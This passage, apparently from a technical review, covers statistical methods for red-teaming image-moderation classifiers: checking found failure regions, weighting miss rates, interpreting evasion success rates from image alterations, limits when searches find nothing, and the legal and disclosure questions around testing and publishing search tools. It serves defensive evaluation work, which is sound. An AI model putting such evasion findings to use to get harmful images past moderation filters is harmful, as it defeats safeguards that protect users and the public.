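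The tester needs to check each description on fresh images, however it was produced. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% on each of 100 descriptions, and the tester runs 20 images of each. The probability that at least one description will show an error rate of 30% or more by luck is about two in three. Retesting that description on the same 20 images would give the same misleading rate.

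The tester should settle the wording of the description before generating new images, preferably with a second generator as well. A judge who doesn't know the classifier's verdicts should check whether each image fits the description and label it as safe or unsafe. The tester also needs comparison images that have the same correct label but lack the suspected attribute, as Liu and colleagues' definition of an error slice requires.

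Here is an invented example for false alarms. A search suggests that a classifier wrongly blocks swimmers at indoor pools under red lighting, and the tester generates 150 safe images for each variation:

| Description | Safe images blocked, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Swimmers, indoor pool, red lighting | 60 (40%) |
| Swimmers, indoor pool, ordinary lighting | 14 (9%) |
| Swimmers, outdoors, red lighting | 57 (38%) |
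| Indoor pool, red lighting, no people | 5 (3%) |

Changing the lighting cuts the failure rate by 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 40. Moving the scene outdoors makes little difference. The better description is therefore "swimmers under red lighting", which also covers failures outside the original group. Chen and colleagues also reach short descriptions, but they start with the subject alone.

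*GH-ESD* (2025) partly automates the check for models that locate objects. It proposes explanations for the errors, then uses a VLM to link each explanation to specific parts of the images.

### Searching for false alarms

Most of these searches look for missed objects or unsafe images. SafetyPairs can reveal false alarms through its edited pictures, and the demographic audit measured them on a fixed set of photographs, but neither used one false alarm to decide where to look for the next.

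A search for wrongly blocked images would need a large supply of safe images close to the policy's boundary, such as medical illustrations or pictures of contact sports or classical sculpture. It could then count every block as a success and use the classifier's scores to choose what to test next. But generators sometimes produce unsafe images from harmless prompts. When the classifier blocks these images, the search would wrongly count them as successes and favour those prompts. People would therefore have to check the blocked images, though they should see less disturbing material than in a search for unsafe images that the classifier misses.

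The tester would also want to know how often people request each kind of picture, because a classifier that blocks 2% of ordinary beach photographs may affect more users than one that blocks half of all pictures of a rare sculpture.

False alarm rates may also take more images to measure than miss rates, because they are often low. Detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% false alarm rate takes about 2,300 safe images in each group, compared with about 40 unsafe images in each group for a 30% and a 60% miss rate. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

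## What a found failure does and does not prove

Sample-size calculations like these assume that the tester draws images at random within each group. A search instead concentrates on images that seem likely to make the classifier fail, so its results need more careful interpretation.

### From misses found to an overall miss rate

In the earlier example of 20 equally common types of scene, the classifier's true miss rate is 3.4%. A targeted search records misses on 16.7% of its images because it takes 210 of its 400 images from the bad type, which supplies only 5% of all unsafe images. Reporting 16.7% as the classifier's miss rate would overstate it almost fivefold.

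To correct for this, the tester calculates a miss rate for each type and weights it by how common that type really is:

m = Σ wₖmₖ

Here wₖ is the share of all unsafe images that belong to type k, and mₖ is the measured miss rate for that type. On average, the classifier misses 63 of the 210 images of the bad type (30%) and 3.8 of the 190 others (2%). The weighted rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.4%.

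A small bias remains because a type that does badly by chance in the first stage may get 200 more images, which correct the fluke, but a type that does well by chance gets none. Averaged over many runs, including those that pick the wrong type, the weighted estimate is about 3.15%. Using only the first ten images of each type removes the bias, but the estimate is then typically off by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.85 if the tester had spread all 400 images evenly. A tester who wants both a list of weak spots and an overall miss rate should set aside a random sample to estimate the miss rate.

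Getting the weights wrong does far more damage. The same search results fit very different overall rates, depending on how common the bad type is:

| Share of unsafe images that belong to the bad type | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 10.4% |

Outside testers seldom know what share of unsafe images each scene type makes up, because they can't see what people request. The operator has records, but the shares must be based on all unsafe images, including those the classifier missed. Blocked images are the easiest to count, but the more of a type the classifier misses, the more that count understates the type's share. Counting only blocked images would make the type with the high miss rate appear to be 3.6% of unsafe images instead of 5%. If the classifier missed 95% of that type, its apparent share would fall to 0.3%.

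The shares also change, since more users will ask for a certain kind of scene if they learn that it gets past the filter. A free-text search, or a trained prompt writer like the one Xie and colleagues built, has no fixed list of types to weight.

If a tester retests the description of a failure region on fresh images and the classifier misses 30% of the unsafe ones, that is a sound estimate of the miss rate for that description and that generator. Estimating harm to users also requires knowing how often images that fit the description come up in real use.

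### What a success rate is a share of

Published success rates often leave out the images that a classifier missed from the start. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering an image changed the verdicts of three commercial moderation services. They first submitted every image unaltered and kept only those that the service flagged. Their success rate is the share of these images that the service passed once altered.

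The study includes the counts from this first step:

| Image collection | Service | Images submitted | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPD (pornography) | OpenAI | 1,000 | 912 | 88 |
| LSPD (pornography) | Amazon Rekognition | 1,000 | 962 | 38 |
| LSPD (pornography) | Google SafeSearch | 1,000 | 985 | 15 |
| UnsafeBench (three categories) | OpenAI | 3,010 | 704 | 2,306 |
| Hateful Memes | OpenAI | 11,605 | 1,337 | 10,268 |

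There is a good reason for this design. The labels in a collection may not match a service's own policy, as Google's relabelling of UnsafeBench showed, and Alecci and colleagues wanted to measure stability separately from accuracy. But a reader who takes the success rate for a miss rate will usually get too low a figure. If a classifier misses a share m of unsafe images before any alteration, and a share a of the rest afterwards, its new miss rate is

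m′ = m + (1 − m)a

One alteration to the pornographic images had a success rate of 8.11% against OpenAI's service and 6.29% against Google's, so OpenAI's appears about 1.3 times as vulnerable. These rates leave out the images that each service had already missed before the alteration. Including them gives miss rates of 16.2% for OpenAI and 7.7% for Google, a ratio of 2.1, assuming that each service still misses those images after they are altered.

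On UnsafeBench, even this correction isn't possible, because the 3,010 images include safe ones and the study doesn't report how many of the 2,306 passed images were unsafe. The most effective of the three fixed alterations changed the verdict on 34.66% of the 704 flagged images, which is 244. If every flagged image was unsafe, that result fits any of these cases:

| Unsafe images among the 3,010 | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
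|---|---|---|
| 704 | 0% | 34.7% |
| 1,200 | 41.3% | 61.7% |
| 1,500 | 53.1% | 69.3% |

Some of the 704 images may also have been safe ones that the service flagged by mistake. When an alteration makes the service pass one of these, the new verdict is correct, but the alteration still counts towards the success rate.

The 1,337 memes are even harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service's hate category applies only to text, so the service may have flagged many of the memes for violence or sexual content. The success rate on the memes may therefore measure little about hatred.

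### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester runs n unsafe images through a classifier and it blocks them all. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would give the result a chance of less than 5%. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

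| Tests without a miss | Exact upper limit on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A single miss raises the 3 to about 4.7.

Even a valid limit on the miss rate can allow a lot of harm. If a classifier with a miss rate of 0.1% receives a million unsafe pictures a week, it lets through 1,000 of them. The limit for any one type of scene is also much higher than the overall limit. If the 400 tests cover 20 types equally, each type has had only 20 tests, and its miss rate could be as high as 13.9%.

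The formula requires independent tests drawn from the population that the claim is about. An adaptive search violates this because each test depends on earlier results. When the search keeps returning to similar prompts, each one adds less information. Suppose it makes 1,000 images, 25 from each of 40 prompts, and the verdicts on images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula that reduced nine language-model judges to about two, the 1,000 images are equivalent to 1,000/(1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 77 independent tests, so the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 3.9%.

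An adaptive search that is good at finding failures but finds none can also provide stronger evidence than random tests. The 3/n formula doesn't measure how much stronger. To find out, the tester can plant weaknesses in a copy of the classifier, as Liu and colleagues did with their X-ray classifiers, and count how many the search finds. Finding no failures in the original classifier is much stronger evidence if the search found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses than if it found three, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

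Choosing when to stop causes another problem. A classifier with a miss rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing a 100-image test without a miss. If the tester runs five such tests and reports only the best, there is about a 90% chance that the reported test has no misses.

Gaps in the generator are worse, since more tests don't fill them. Let g be the share of unsafe images in real use that the tester's generator can't draw. The tests put no limit on the miss rate for those images, so the overall limit is

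(1 − g) × 3/n + g

With 3,000 clean tests and g = 2%, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.1%, and a million more tests would only lower it to 2%. The tester has to use a second generator or real photographs to learn more. A judge that misses the same images as the classifier creates a similar gap.

### When an error is a defect

A miss is an error only under a particular policy, and an operator with a different policy may have nothing to fix. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark that tests whether classifiers change their verdicts when the policy changes. Its 2,000 cases use only 265 images, each paired with several policies. For 262 of the images, the correct verdict is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others.

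The 28 policies combine seven kinds of risk, such as nudity and violence, with settings such as family services, medical education and journalism. For example, the medical policy on nudity permits it in medical or educational pictures, while the family policy forbids it everywhere. In each case, the classifier receives one policy for each kind of risk and should block the image if any of the seven policies forbids it.

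The team labeled the cases by separating what an image shows from whether the policy allows it. Three VLMs recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict under each policy, so a tester can trace a change in the correct answer to a specific rule.

The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases in which the image is the same but the correct answers differ. A classifier gets credit only for answering both correctly. If it ignores the policy and always gives an image the same verdict, it scores zero, while one that flips a coin for every case scores 25 on average. The table gives some of the results in percent, averaged over the benchmark's two halves:

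| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – |

The first four models did worse than chance on the last measure, which suggests that they often gave both cases in a pair the same verdict. GuardReasoner-VL's F1 score doesn't show this, because about half the cases are unsafe and a model that blocked everything would score about 67.

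PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own classifier, was trained partly on matched cases of this kind. It was 86.3% accurate on policies from the family used in its training but 69.9% accurate on new ones. Its lead shows that training helps, but an operator who writes a new policy should expect a higher error rate than the average.

People who applied the policies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 88% of cases in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other, so a single disagreement between a classifier and a label is weak evidence that the classifier is at fault. The recorded facts may be wrong, or the policy may be ambiguous. Song and colleagues note that their policies are mostly in English and follow a structured format, so the results may not carry over to long or loosely worded rules.

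Every failure that a search records therefore needs the policy text attached. A search that used the strictest policy from Piao and colleagues, which forbids even a kiss, could fill a report with "misses" that are images most operators would want their filters to allow.

If the classifier reads a written policy, the tester can also learn something about why it missed an image. Suppose a classifier passes a picture of a knife attack under a policy that forbids "graphic content". The tester runs the classifier again with a policy that forbids knife attacks. If it now blocks the picture, it can recognise the attack, and the operator may need only to rewrite the policy. If it still passes the picture, the operator probably has to improve the classifier. A classifier that blocks a museum's photograph of a sword may also be following a policy that forbids all weapons, in which case the policy is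 at fault.

### Images that testers may not make

The law prevents testers from searching some categories directly, above all sexual images of children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK even if AI made them. A tester who generated them to check whether a filter would block them could therefore commit an offence.

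According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law prevents companies from testing whether AI can produce child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or puts them at significant legal risk if they do. As a result, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix works. In November 2025, the government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers.

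The resulting provision is section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a defence for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, which may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make it an offence to breach the conditions. Until the regulations exist and a tester has an authorisation under them, section 111 gives that tester no protection. It also doesn't require anyone to carry out testing.

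Section 111 covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of" prohibited material. That wording fits a test of a complete image generator, including its filter. It fits less clearly when a tester runs a separate classifier on illegal images to measure its miss rate, since a classifier doesn't create anything. The regulations or the terms of an authorisation would have to settle what the phrase "in connection with" such testing covers.

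In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a similar conflict for companies that want to make their models safer. Arkansas's possession law exempts adversarial testing, but a state exemption doesn't protect anyone from stricter federal law. The article quotes a call for Congress to pass a narrow exemption from prosecution. It also suggests the Department of Justice could publish a letter protecting such tests, since the department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers.

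For these categories, a report may list no failures only because nobody ran any tests, and the 3/n formula sets no limit when n = 0. Testers can use lawful pictures to check related abilities, such as whether one model recognises adult nudity and another estimates age from ordinary family photographs. But good results on each ability separately don't give a miss rate for the combination, where the errors might occur.

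### Whether retraining repairs a region

The obvious response to a failure region is to add the missed images to the classifier's training data. A good score on those same images afterwards proves little, because the classifier may have memorised them. Here is an invented example, in which the operator retrains a classifier on 60 unsafe night scenes that it had missed:

| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
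|---|---|---|
| The 60 training images | 60 missed | 0 missed |
| 150 new unsafe night scenes | 45 missed (30%) | 12 missed (8%) |
| 200 new safe night scenes | 4 blocked (2%) | 30 blocked (15%) |

The second row shows that the improvement extends beyond the training images. The third row shows that part of it came from treating darkness as a sign of danger. If the service produces 1,000 unsafe and 100,000 safe night scenes a month, retraining prevents 220 misses and causes 13,000 more false alarms. Adding safe night scenes to the training data would discourage this shortcut. The safe pasted patches discouraged a similar one in DALL-E 3's classifier, as did edited pairs in small classifiers.

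The ablations that Song and colleagues ran show how much the form of the training matters. They trained their classifiers in two stages and used the second stage to teach them about matched cases, in which the same image is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. They ran this stage with and without a term that compares the two cases directly and requires the forbidding policy to produce the higher "unsafe" score. The F1 scores, averaged over familiar and new policies, were:

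| Classifier | After the first stage | Second stage without the comparison | Second stage with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard (3B) | 65.8 | 56.1 | 66.7 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 72.9 | 59.2 | 76.9 |

More training on difficult cases made both classifiers worse when the comparison was left out. When it was included, the smaller classifier barely improved, while the larger one's Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on new policies but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar ones. An operator who checked only the new policies would have missed this drop.

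Retraining under one policy can also damage a classifier's ability to follow others. Piao and colleagues found that VLM classifiers trained on a single policy did much worse on unfamiliar policies, and that some became worse at following instructions in general. Failures found under one operator's rules could therefore be poor training material for a classifier that many operators share.

After the operator retrains the classifier, the tester should search again, first retraining any trained part of the search. Otherwise, the search may find nothing only because it learned the old classifier's weaknesses. Even if the second search finds as many misses as the first, the repair may have worked. In the example with 20 types of scene, the operator might cut the miss rate for the worst type from 30% to 2%, and the search would then move on to the next-worst. The miss rate on fresh images from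 the original region shows whether the repair worked, and the rates on neighbouring scenes show how far the improvement extends. If the operator trained only on red-lit swimmers at indoor pools, for example, the tester could check red-lit swimmers outdoors.

### The case for and against publishing search tools

Researchers who build a search have to decide whether to release the code, the trained prompt writer and the failures the search found. Releasing them lets others check the results, which matters because success rates in this field depend so heavily on the judge and the denominator used. It also lets smaller operators test classifiers they didn't build. Alecci and colleagues released their experimental materials to support replication and further research.

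The main argument on the other side, from the same study, is that evading a moderation service can require few resources and be easy to automate, while defending it may require extra checks, additional classifiers or human review. An attacker needs only one weakness, but the operator has to deal with all of them. Publishing a search tool makes weaknesses easier to find for both, but the attacker may be able to use it at once while the operator spends months on a repair. If the classifier is an open-weight model, people may keep running the old version after its developer fixes it.

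How much a release helps an attacker depends on what it contains. A competent programmer could rebuild a simple loop like FLIRT's from the published description, so withholding the code would give little protection. A prompt-writing model trained on thousands of misses is harder to copy, because an attacker would have to repeat the search and the training. Such a model may also work on systems it wasn't trained against, as the one by Xie and colleagues did, so it is the riskiest part to publish. Average results for each kind of scene carry much less risk and are enough for an operator to know where to look.

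Some tools may also be illegal to share. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to help create sexual images of children. The official legislation website lists that section as not yet in force. The testing defence can cover this offence, but only for authorised testers.

One compromise, used in computer security, is for researchers to tell the company first and publish later. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing that follows rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. This would remove one reason for outside testers to keep quiet about what they find, but a company's promise can't protect them from criminal prosecution.

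Advance disclosure works best when one company controls the classifier and can update it. When hundreds of services have downloaded the same open-weight model, nobody can notify them all, so a public description of the failure region may be their only warning.

Publishing the failed images may also lead developers to train on them, and the classifier's next version will then do well on those images whether or not the region is fixed. Researchers can keep a second set from the same region private and use it only for retesting. They have much less reason to withhold anything about false alarms, since a tool that finds wrongly blocked harmless images is of little use to someone trying to get harmful ones through.
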